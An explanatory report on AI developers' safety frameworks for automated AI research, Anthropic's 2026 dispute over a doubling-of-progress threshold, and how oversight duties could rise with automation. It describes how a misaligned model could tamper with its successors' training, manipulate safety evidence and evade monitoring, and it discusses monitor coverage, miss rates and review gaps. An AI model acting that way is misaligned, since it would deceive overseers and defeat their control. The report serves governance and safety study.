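# Graduated safeguards that rise with measured automation of AI research

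## How do AI companies' safety rules treat automated AI research today?

The few companies that train the most capable AI models already use them to write code, run experiments and analyse results. Several have published safety frameworks, which are policies that list which capabilities call for which protections, and automated AI research is one of the listed capabilities. The frameworks mostly use thresholds, with ordinary protections below a stated line and stricter ones above it. Graduated safeguards are a proposal for developers to strengthen protections in steps, or continuously, as AI systems take over more of the work of building AI. No developer or regulator appears to use protections that rise smoothly with a measured quantity.

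### Automation and acceleration

*AI research automation* is how much of AI research and development AI systems do instead of people. *AI-driven acceleration* is how much faster AI capabilities improve because of that automation. A high degree of automation can produce a much smaller acceleration. In an invented example, a research project spends half its time on human work and half waiting for training runs to finish. If AI tools make the human half ten times faster, the project takes 55% of its former time, a speed-up of about 1.8 times, even though AI now does most of the work people used to do.

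Figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, show such a gap. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that staff estimated they were around 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model as without AI, while benchmark scores of its models were growing at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. The productivity estimate comes from informal polls and interviews and may be much too high. Even so, a duty tied to productivity would probably begin well before one tied to the pace of progress.

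### Why automated research counts as a risk

The most direct concern is that if AI systems make AI research much faster, other dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, will arrive sooner too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives this as one reason for testing AI systems' abilities in AI research ahead of other fields such as energy or robotics, since faster AI research could make all the other threats in the policy develop very quickly. Work on safeguards does not automatically speed up to match. If a company needs a year to build a defence and used to see the need for it a year ahead, it has only six months' warning when progress doubles in speed.

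Theft becomes more serious for the same reason. Google DeepMind argues in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that anyone with unrestricted access to such a model could go on to build more powerful ones.

Human oversight may also weaken. People read less of the work when AI systems produce more of it, and that work includes the testing a company uses to judge its own safety. Anthropic expects that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that they might by then be good at deception and obscuring evidence. It recommends that developers at that point consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence.

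A misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, would also have opportunities inside an AI company to tamper with the training of its successors and with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. Anthropic has a separate threshold for this danger, which a model can reach well before it can replace researchers. A model meets the threshold if it has extensive access to sensitive assets, people rely on it heavily, and it has at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. The companies present these as arguments about what could happen.

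### How an "if this capability, then these protections" rule works

In a safety framework, a company makes conditional promises to address such worries. It describes how a model could contribute to severe harm and sets a threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need for that harm to become realistic. It then tests its models at intervals and tries to notice when one is approaching a threshold, early enough to prepare. Google DeepMind, for instance, sets "alert thresholds" below the actual ones, so that its staff look closely at a model that might otherwise cross a threshold between two rounds of testing.

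The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or store a model if its capabilities were far enough from every threshold, or if it had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were already in place. People who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can still agree on this kind of promise, and companies don't have to adopt the strictest protections before a model's capabilities call for them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR found capability thresholds in the policies of nine developers, including Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

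The effect of a safety rule depends heavily on whether the company holds back public release, use by its own staff, or further training until the protections are ready. For biological weapons, holding back release makes sense because the danger comes mostly from outside users. But a model can speed up AI research without being released, so a rule that holds back only public release would not cover the main case.

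The protections, or duties, are of three kinds:

- **Security** duties guard models and systems. The main object is a model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone with enough computing power could copy and run. Developers often describe the strength of this protection with a scale of five security levels from RAND, an American research institute.
- **Oversight** duties put people and monitoring systems over the work that AI does, through logs, code review, limits on what a model may touch, and tests of its behaviour.
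- **Disclosure** duties oblige the company to report what it has found to the public, to outside reviewers or to the authorities.

### Anthropic: progress at twice the earlier rate

Anthropic has repeatedly changed its threshold for AI research since adding it in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels, one for models that could fully automate entry-level research work and a higher one for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic (2026) conceded that by February 2026 it was getting harder to rule out the lower level with confidence, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than the company liked. It then completely rewrote the policy that month.

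Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic counts the threshold as met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the earlier rate. It must also be plausible that the doubling comes in substantial part from automated research or engineering, rather than from more staff, more computing power or general productivity, so that the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration.

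Anthropic illustrates the doubling with an example. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9). If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which would ordinarily take three years. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its pace.

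To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress on record without such help, measured over at least three generations of models. Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI only makes up for a slowdown in other sources of progress. For example, if a stalled chip supply would have halved the pace of progress and AI tools restored it, AI would have doubled the rate relative to a world without it, but the overall pace would not have risen. Anthropic chose this rule because it wants to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves AI, and a steady pace may not speed up. As a result, AI could do a very large part of the research without the threshold being met. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

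The test is easier to meet because "plausible" means the company need not prove that AI caused the doubling, and "expect" lets it act on a forecast. Anthropic did act on a forecast on 10 November 2026, when it declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold on the basis of expected future models, as Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Whether its existing models had already crossed a threshold is in dispute. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed what METR calls an "early warning threshold". Version 3.4 has no threshold of that name, but Anthropic does suggest there that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding versions of the same protections. That would give it a graduated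 series of thresholds instead of one.

The duties come in two columns, one for what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and one for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plan includes:

- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development work and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by human or AI insiders
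- systematic tests of Claude's tendencies, partly by examining the model's internal workings
- an in-house team that finds ways around its safeguards better than the outside participants in its reward programme do
- published Risk Reports on all of this, with review by at least one outside expert.

The industry column is stricter. Under it, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that neither a top-tier state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could cause catastrophe with its models. Guarding against such states would probably take security at about RAND's level 4. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard unilaterally.

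Crossing the threshold changes less than this list suggests, because Anthropic pursues several of the items as goals with target dates regardless. It had launched the security projects by April 2026, and according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* it completed the in-house testing goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months in any case, and these must cover any internal model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Crossing the threshold does add a firm requirement of outside review when the public version of a Risk Report omits information that matters for judging the risk. It also adds a promise to delay development if Anthropic has a clear lead and lacks a strong safety argument, which is narrower than the pledge to pause that the company dropped in February 2026.

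A newer oversight measure does not depend on the threshold. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, The Straits Times). He recommended a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

### OpenAI: High and Critical self-improvement

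OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has had a Preparedness Framework since December 2023 and released a second version with *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework tracks "AI self-improvement" alongside biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. OpenAI explains in its *Preparedness Framework* that self-improvement capabilities could create new challenges for human control of AI systems.

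OpenAI sets two levels for each capability. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. According to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition*, systems that reach High need adequate safeguards before deployment, and those that reach Critical also need them during development.

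OpenAI classifies a model as High for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. OpenAI accepts as a sign of this either an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists or a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

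OpenAI's requirements are thin compared with Anthropic's. At High, OpenAI requires security controls, chiefly against theft of the model. When the second version of the framework came out, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had written no safeguards for Critical. OpenAI promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified some.

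OpenAI was still applying the two levels in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity for a coming model. That month it also said it would rewrite its safety rules.

### Google DeepMind: acceleration below automation

Google DeepMind's framework (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) comes closest to graduated safeguards. It treats machine-learning research and misalignment together and has three levels for them.

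The lowest level is a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it understands its circumstances and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. The company then periodically assesses the remaining risk, including from use by its own staff, and adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning if it finds the risk unacceptable.

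The next level, "ML R&D acceleration level 1", applies when people's use of a model in AI development has substantially accelerated AI progress from historical rates. The framework does not quantify "substantially". It recommends security level 3, which may include measures to stop anyone from gaining access alone and to prevent data from leaving the company. Google DeepMind does not recommend a higher security level because it expects acceleration to come from whole systems of models and workflows, so a thief who took only the weights would gain less.

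Google DeepMind's highest level for automated AI research is "ML R&D automation level 1". A model reaches this level if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that works on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. For such models, Google DeepMind recommends security level 4, with isolated weights and better-protected data centres, even if this substantially hinders innovation. It adds that the whole frontier AI field must do the same.

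Google DeepMind also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, for either of the two upper levels. Its governance body must approve the case before external release and before high-risk internal use, but further training can proceed before approval. The commitment to disclose is weaker, since the company only "aims" to share relevant information with governments if a model at one of these levels poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the tracked levels an improvement but criticises the continued reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

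### The rules side by side

Anthropic sets its threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress, OpenAI sets its Critical threshold at a fivefold speed-up, and Google DeepMind leaves the amount to judgement. The baselines also differ, since OpenAI compares with 2024 and Anthropic with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. The same year of progress could therefore count differently under each rule.

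Anthropic's rules also put full automation at the same threshold as a doubling of progress, and either one crosses it, while Google DeepMind's rules put full automation at a higher threshold with stronger security. As AI goes from assisting every researcher to replacing whole teams, none of the three companies has a duty that depends on the share of research work AI does.

All three also leave themselves the option to reduce their safeguards if competitors have weaker ones. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security if it matches what other developers apply to similar models, and OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

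| Developer and level | Measure | Value | Duties | Form of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Acceleration, or full automation | Double the earlier rate of progress, plausibly due in substantial part to AI; or replacement of all its research scientists and engineers within a factor of five on cost | Security research, logging of AI development, alignment tests, Risk Reports; outside review compulsory if the public report omits important information | Single threshold |
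| OpenAI, High self-improvement | Help to researchers | Equal to a very capable mid-career engineer for every researcher, against 2024 | Security controls before deployment | Lower step of a two-step ladder |
| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement | Full automation, or acceleration | An AI agent better than human research scientists; or a model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | Safeguards during development; a halt until OpenAI has specified them | Upper step of a two-step ladder |
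| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Stealth and situational awareness | The company cannot rule out significant undermining of human control | Periodic risk assessment, with added safeguards if needed | Lowest step of a three-step ladder |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | Acceleration | "Substantially" faster than historical rates, no number | Security level 3; safety case before release and high-risk internal use | Middle step of a three-step ladder |
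| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | Full automation | The work of any AI research team at Google, at comparable cost | Security level 4; safety case before release and high-risk internal use | Top step of a three-step ladder |

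## What goes wrong when all duties hang on one line?

Anthropic's doubling rule is a single-threshold rule, meaning that all the added duties begin at one measured value. Such rules have a cliff effect, in which a very small change in the measured value causes a large change in duties. Under a hypothetical rule, a company must log all its AI development and accept outside review once its models improve at twice the old pace. It owes neither duty at 1.98 times the old pace and both at 2.02 times. The danger is practically the same at those two values, and the company probably couldn't measure the difference.

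In 2026 Anthropic came so close to its line that people with inside access to its data could not settle whether it had crossed.

### Anthropic's year at the line

In its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Outsiders could not examine much of the remaining evidence, which included internal tests of AI research skill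 and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

More broadly, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6, which supported the same conclusion, and on the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence.

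Anthropic's second Risk Report followed in mid-August and covered February to July. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but was noticeably less confident because its best task-based tests had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Models score so well on a saturated test that it no longer separates strong models from stronger ones. Anthropic therefore relied more on trends, and Zinner quotes its finding that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". The company was fairly confident that causes other than AI had started the 2025 speed-up, but thought its models had become a key factor in sustaining it.

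METR was inside the company by then, and on 5 November it published two documents. In its review of the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold, which Zinner takes to be the doubling test. METR had also read the private version of the report, and calculated that Anthropic's figures in it implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

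METR's other document was its October assessment of Anthropic's pace, which it worked on from 12 August to 29 October. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had run at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also considered evidence that Anthropic had it redact, and its overall judgement was "roughly twice" the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, an estimate METR called very uncertain.

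Anthropic also changed what it told investors during the same weeks. Its share prospectus of 26 October warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened to it in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had no part in the assessment, compared METR's public findings with the wording of Anthropic's policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. The pace of progress had roughly doubled, and METR thought AI was probably the main reason it was still that fast, so both conditions looked satisfied to her.

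On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the technical document for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it declared the threshold met, based on models it expected to build. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's trajectory.

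Anthropic has published less of its reasoning than it promised. On 5 November its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would share its own analysis of the pace within weeks, including where it stood against its policy (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The declaration states where the company stands but does not include the analysis. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Zinner looked for a separate announcement on the company's website two days later and found none.

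### A gap of a tenth

The published estimates sit strikingly close to the line, and they do not rise in an orderly way over time. Two come from Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents it releases with its models. The newsletter thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls the lower of them, from the card for Claude Opus 5.5. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

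| Pace (earlier rate = 1) | Whose estimate | Basis | Told by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Anthropic | Leading indicators in the public August report | Zinner |
| 1.97 | METR | Anthropic's figures in the private August report | Zinner |
| At least 1.5 | Anthropic | Opus 5.5 system card | thezvi |
| 1.7 | Anthropic | Haiku 5.5 system card | Infobae |
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | METR | Benchmark index, with unreleased models | The Indian Express |
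| About 2 (1.3 to 3) | METR | All the evidence METR saw | Infobae |

METR's estimate was 1.9 and Anthropic's was 1.7, mainly because METR included new models that Anthropic had not released. That left METR's estimate only 0.1 from the line. The baseline matters just as much. METR cautions that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster. If the true earlier rate were a tenth higher, 1.9 would fall to about 1.7. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. There is no obviously right way to make any of these choices, and under a single-threshold rule each could decide whether the duties apply.

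A yes-or-no test also doesn't show how close a company is to the line. Anthropic's public statement in August, "less than a factor of 2", is true of 1.97 and would have been equally true of 1.2. A government would want to know the actual figure when deciding how quickly to prepare.

The near-tie probably did only modest practical harm in Anthropic's case, since the company had already started much of the required work. The case is therefore good evidence that a company can end up in a near-tie, but weaker evidence that this does harm. The harm would grow with the size of the duty. If the rule had required Anthropic to stop training at 2.0, a disagreement over whether to count three unreleased models could have decided whether the company's most valuable project went ahead.

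### Reasons to report a lower number

A company that measures itself at 2.05 but can plausibly argue for 1.95 escapes all the duties at once, and the stricter the duties, the more reason it has to make that argument. It has many ways to do so, because it chooses the benchmarks, the baseline period and the models to include, and it judges how much of the speed-up AI caused.

The errors METR identified at Anthropic were convenient for the company. The miscounted survey answer made the models look less useful to researchers than the data showed. METR also found that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. These are only two cases, one of them a single survey response, and they don't establish intent.

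There is also evidence against the suspicion. Anthropic invited METR in and gave it data that almost no outsider had seen. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. And in the same month that it planned to go public, in what KSL describes as possibly the largest offering ever, the company declared that it had met its own threshold.

A less flattering reading of that last fact is that Anthropic had an unusually strong legal reason to disclose the crossing in 2026, because investors can sue a company selling shares over risks it leaves out. Admitting the crossing also obliged Anthropic to do little it had not already planned. A company facing burdensome duties and with no pending share sale would have more reason to understate its automation, and no case so far shows how such a company would behave.

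### When the line and the danger separate

METR judged the July models to be low risk and, in the same review, found it plausible that they had crossed the line. These findings are consistent because the doubling test measures the speed of a trend and does not directly measure how much harm the current models could do. According to Infobae, Anthropic's staff told METR that progress still came mainly from people using AI as an assistant, not from fully autonomous AI contributions. A model that helps people work twice as fast has fewer chances to sabotage its successors than one that works alone.

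Danger can also grow while the pace of research stays below the line. Anthropic warned investors that as it uses Claude to accelerate its own work it "may lose visibility across certain processes", to the point where no group of people could easily understand and control them. This risk depends on how much work nobody reads any more, and so on automation, which can run far ahead of acceleration. At a hypothetical company, projects spend 60% of their time waiting for experiments to run and 40% on human work. If AI makes the human part ten times faster, a project takes 64% of its former time, so research runs about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the human work took no time, the speed-up would be only about 1.7, so the company could automate almost everything its researchers do without ever doubling its pace through automation alone.

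Such a company would meet Anthropic's alternative test, full replacement of its researchers, only at the very end of the process. A company in which AI did nine-tenths of the work, at 1.6 times the old pace, would meet neither test, even though its staff would no longer know most of what was going on.

Crossing the line is better evidence about the near future than about present danger. Cotra regards METR's report as the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, even though she does not dispute that the July models were safe enough. She worries that faster research will produce better models, which will speed up research further. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop progress over the following twelve months, but it had no confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment. A single line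 has to serve as both an alarm about current models and a forecast, and Anthropic's two statements of 9 and 10 November show how hard it is to do both.

### The stretch before the line

The strongest practical objection to a single line concerns what happens before a company reaches it. A doubling of overall progress comes late, because AI must speed up researchers by far more than two times to cause it. Cotra estimates how much more.

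Cotra starts from effective compute, which is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. AI that does research mainly improves the algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the algorithms must supply all of the extra progress, so doubling the overall rate requires them to improve more than twice as fast as before. If the two contribute equally, as in Anthropic's threefold example, algorithms must improve at three times their old rate. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

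Research takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes a formula from economics (a Cobb-Douglas function) in which the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. To make discovery two to three times faster with the same computing power, labour must become four to nine times as productive. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones more quickly, while the number of human researchers grows at its old rate. She thinks the necessary speed-up of labour may be about tenfold after several months at the higher pace.

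Cotra calls the result very uncertain, and it assumes that labour and computing power have equal weight. If labour mattered more, a smaller speed-up would be enough. She notes that the figure fits the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for themselves, up from about half that a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. But METR regards those informal polls as very weak evidence, so the match adds little. The broader conclusion is more secure than the number. On any plausible weights, a company passes through a long stretch in which AI transforms its researchers' daily work while a rule tied to overall progress requires nothing.

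Detection adds a further delay. In METR's data the faster pace began around October 2025, and Anthropic declared the threshold met thirteen months later. At 1.9 times the old rate, the company made about two years' worth of progress in that time. Some of this delay is unavoidable, because AI's share of the speed-up grew gradually and a short burst of good results could have been luck. But benchmark scores also lag behind research, because they reflect work that a model's developers finished months before. This is why it matters so much that Anthropic is free to act on what it expects.

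Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to have its new security and monitoring measures in place by the time it reaches the line. This makes the line a deadline for finishing the protections, which works if the company can see it coming. But Anthropic has conceded that it noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards, and outsiders did no better. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

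OpenAI's Critical threshold is much further away. It requires a fivefold pace sustained for several months, and according to an argument on an online forum, about three years' worth of progress will have gone by before OpenAI meets it. This estimate takes "several months" to be six and assumes, in OpenAI's favour, that the pace jumps straight from normal to fivefold and then stays there. Six months at five times the normal pace is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 years' worth of progress, which is rounded up to about three.

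The figure depends heavily on how OpenAI would interpret "several months". Three months would mean 15 months' worth of progress, and eight would mean more than three years' worth. The figure also assumes a sudden jump in pace, but real acceleration would build up, adding progress that the figure leaves out. Suppose the pace climbed from normal to fivefold over one year, by the same percentage every month. That year would bring about 2.5 years' worth of progress, and the qualifying six months would bring another 2.5, for a total of five years' worth in eighteen months. Three years is therefore a reasonable middle value in a range from a little over one year to five or more.

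OpenAI's framework partly addresses this problem in two ways. First, a model also counts as Critical if it surpasses human research scientists, which could happen before the fivefold pace has lasted several months. But the framework gives no test for this, and an AI agent better than the best human researchers would not be an early warning. Second, the framework has a High level below Critical, so some safeguards apply sooner. But the security controls required at High would do little to stop a company's own staff from losing track of what its AI systems are doing.

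The argument's main point still holds after these answers, though the three-year figure is uncertain. A late threshold is a problem because a company needs time to put a safeguard in place after deciding to do so. If AI progress ran at five times the normal pace, a safeguard that takes a year to build would arrive after five years' worth of progress. The halt that OpenAI has promised at Critical would make up for the delay if the company kept its promise, but it would have to do so when its lead over competitors was growing fastest.

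### What a single line does well

A single line is simple enough for outsiders to argue about. Cotra could compare METR's public findings with Anthropic's public policy and reach a conclusion within a day, without confidential data. Journalists, investors and rival laboratories all knew what "twice the earlier rate" meant. Anthropic also had to take a position on whether its models had crossed the line. It had told investors that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and readers could see the change when it removed that sentence on 10 November. If duties rose by a small amount every quarter, outsiders would have no equivalent moment to ask questions.

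Defenders also argue that a fixed line is hard to erode, since moving it means visibly breaking a promise, but the record is mixed. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company dropped that promise in an October 2024 revision and released its first third-level model in May 2025. The main list of changes on the company's website did not mention the deletion, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page showed it. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one included capability thresholds for the fourth level. Those thresholds lacked the detailed "warning sign" tests it had promised.

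About seven months passed between the deletion and the report. The written promise helped, because a journalist could compare the two texts and find the difference, but it did not prevent the weakening or make it public quickly. The 2026 threshold has also changed. On 8 July, Anthropic introduced its rule that AI must raise the pace above the old record, not merely make up for a slowdown elsewhere. That was a week before the date at which METR thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic gave a reason for the change, and it may not have affected the outcome, but a company approaching its own threshold is in a poor position to change it.

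Some people who object to late lines still want a line. The forum post against OpenAI's test proposes a halt once AI agents can succeed half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person two months. This line would come earlier and be easier to measure, and an independent body would decide when a company had reached it. The post's author admits that two months is somewhat arbitrary.

Early warning levels are the most promising repair that keeps the basic form of the rule. If Anthropic had attached lighter duties to a pace of 1.5 times the earlier rate, the autumn's dispute would have mattered much less. The company's own estimate in September was at least 1.5, and METR's best estimate for October was about 2. METR's range extended down to 1.3, so a pace below 1.5 was still possible, but both sides would probably have agreed that the lighter duties applied while they went on arguing about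 whether the pace had reached 2. A company at 1.45 would have the same reasons to shade its estimate downward, but it would gain less by doing so because fewer duties would begin at 1.5.

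## What would duties that rise with automation look like?

An early warning level at 1.5 times the earlier pace would turn Anthropic's single threshold into a ladder of thresholds, each adding some duties. Developers could keep adding thresholds, with fewer new duties at each, until the duties rose almost smoothly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study of how to regulate AI developers, gives the basic argument for smoother duties, which is that most risks vary continuously while thresholds set discrete boundaries. It still accepts thresholds as a pragmatic compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

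A smooth schedule needs the same compromise. It also needs duties that come in amounts, and some of the most important ones don't.

### Three shapes of rule

Each kind of rule is a function D(m). The input m is the measure of automation, such as the percentage of research work that AI leads. The output D is the amount of a duty, such as the number of reports a company owes each year.

- Under a single-threshold rule, D(m) has only two values. The company owes D₀ while m is below a line L, and D₁ once m reaches L.
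- Under a ladder, there are several lines, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. The company starts at D₀ and adds a further amount each time m reaches the next line.
- Under a continuous schedule, D(m) = f(m), where f rises without jumps. A small enough change in m always produces a small change in the duty.

The single-threshold rule is the oldest of the three in AI safety. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) illustrates it with a model that can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. That capability is close to yes-or-no, so a single threshold suits it fairly well. Automation, by contrast, runs from 0% to 100%, and no percentage in between marks an obvious change.

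In practice these shapes overlap. A ladder with a hundred steps of one percentage point is continuous for most purposes, and a curve that rises almost entirely between 24% and 26% is as abrupt as a single threshold at 25%. The cliff effect depends on how much the duty changes over a small range of the measure, so a continuous rule can still have one.

### Which duties can rise a little at a time?

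A duty is divisible if a company can do slightly more of it and get slightly more protection in return. With some duties, a company can do slightly more but won't get slightly more protection.

| Duty | Kind | Unit | Can it rise a little at a time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the authorities or the public | Disclosure | Days between reports | Yes |
| Human review of consequential changes | Oversight | Share of changes, or number a week | Yes, until the company runs out of reviewers |
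| Automated monitoring of AI agents | Oversight | Share of activity | Yes, up to 100% |
| Response to alarms | Oversight | Hours from an agent's action to the fix | Yes |
| Computing power for safety work | Oversight | Share of research computing | Yes |
| Decisions that only people may take | Oversight | Items on a list | One decision at a time |
| An embedded evaluator (an independent assessor working inside the company) | Oversight | Present or absent | Only in number and hours |
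| A higher security level | Security | RAND's levels 1 to 5 | No |
| Isolating the machines that hold the weights | Security | Done or not done | No |

The choice of unit matters a great deal for human review. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's published figures to calculate how little of its AI agents' work people read. On the company's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those flagged. The platform therefore produces about 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read at most about one in a million.

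If a rule required people to read 0.01% of transcripts, Anthropic would have to review 5,000 to 10,000 a week, 100 to 200 times as many as now. At 1%, it would have to review 500,000 to a million. Assuming one reviewer could read 100 a week, the 1% rule would require 5,000 to 10,000 reviewers. A rule that fixed the number of reviews would be affordable, but it would cover a shrinking share of the work as agents multiplied.

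The practical solution is to count only consequential changes, such as edits to training code or to the monitors. The review quota can then rise smoothly, but somebody has to decide which changes are consequential, and a company that wanted less review could argue that fewer changes qualify.

Monitoring already produces numbers that a schedule could use. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes its monitoring by coverage, latency (the delay before a monitor acts) and escalation rate. The monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by Anthropic's agents. Coverage would be a poor choice for a duty that rises with automation, though, because it has little room left to rise. Pistillo and colleagues note that companies report near-complete coverage, with limits such as "most" deployment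 settings.

The quality of the monitoring has more room to improve. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting deliberate flaws in agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security runs a similar test by inserting fake weapons into screeners' X-ray images. A regulator could lower the permitted miss rate as automation rose. The test would probably overstate the company's performance somewhat, since reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

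Required response times could also tighten gradually as automation rises, but a gradual rule could hide a sudden failure. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. That speed depends on having few alarms. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that an incident with 5,000 flags would take 100 weeks to clear at 50 reviews a week, though reviewers could presumably work faster in an emergency.

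Of the oversight duties, a requirement to devote computing power to safety is the easiest to scale with automation. Infobae reports that in one week of July 2026, 6% of Anthropic's computing for AI research and development went to safety work, such as alignment, the study of models' internal workings, and evaluation. A rule could raise the required safety share by one percentage point for every five-point rise in the share of work led by AI, so a company whose AI-led share rose from 1% to 26% would have to add five points. Such a rule would set how much computing goes to safety but would not guarantee results.

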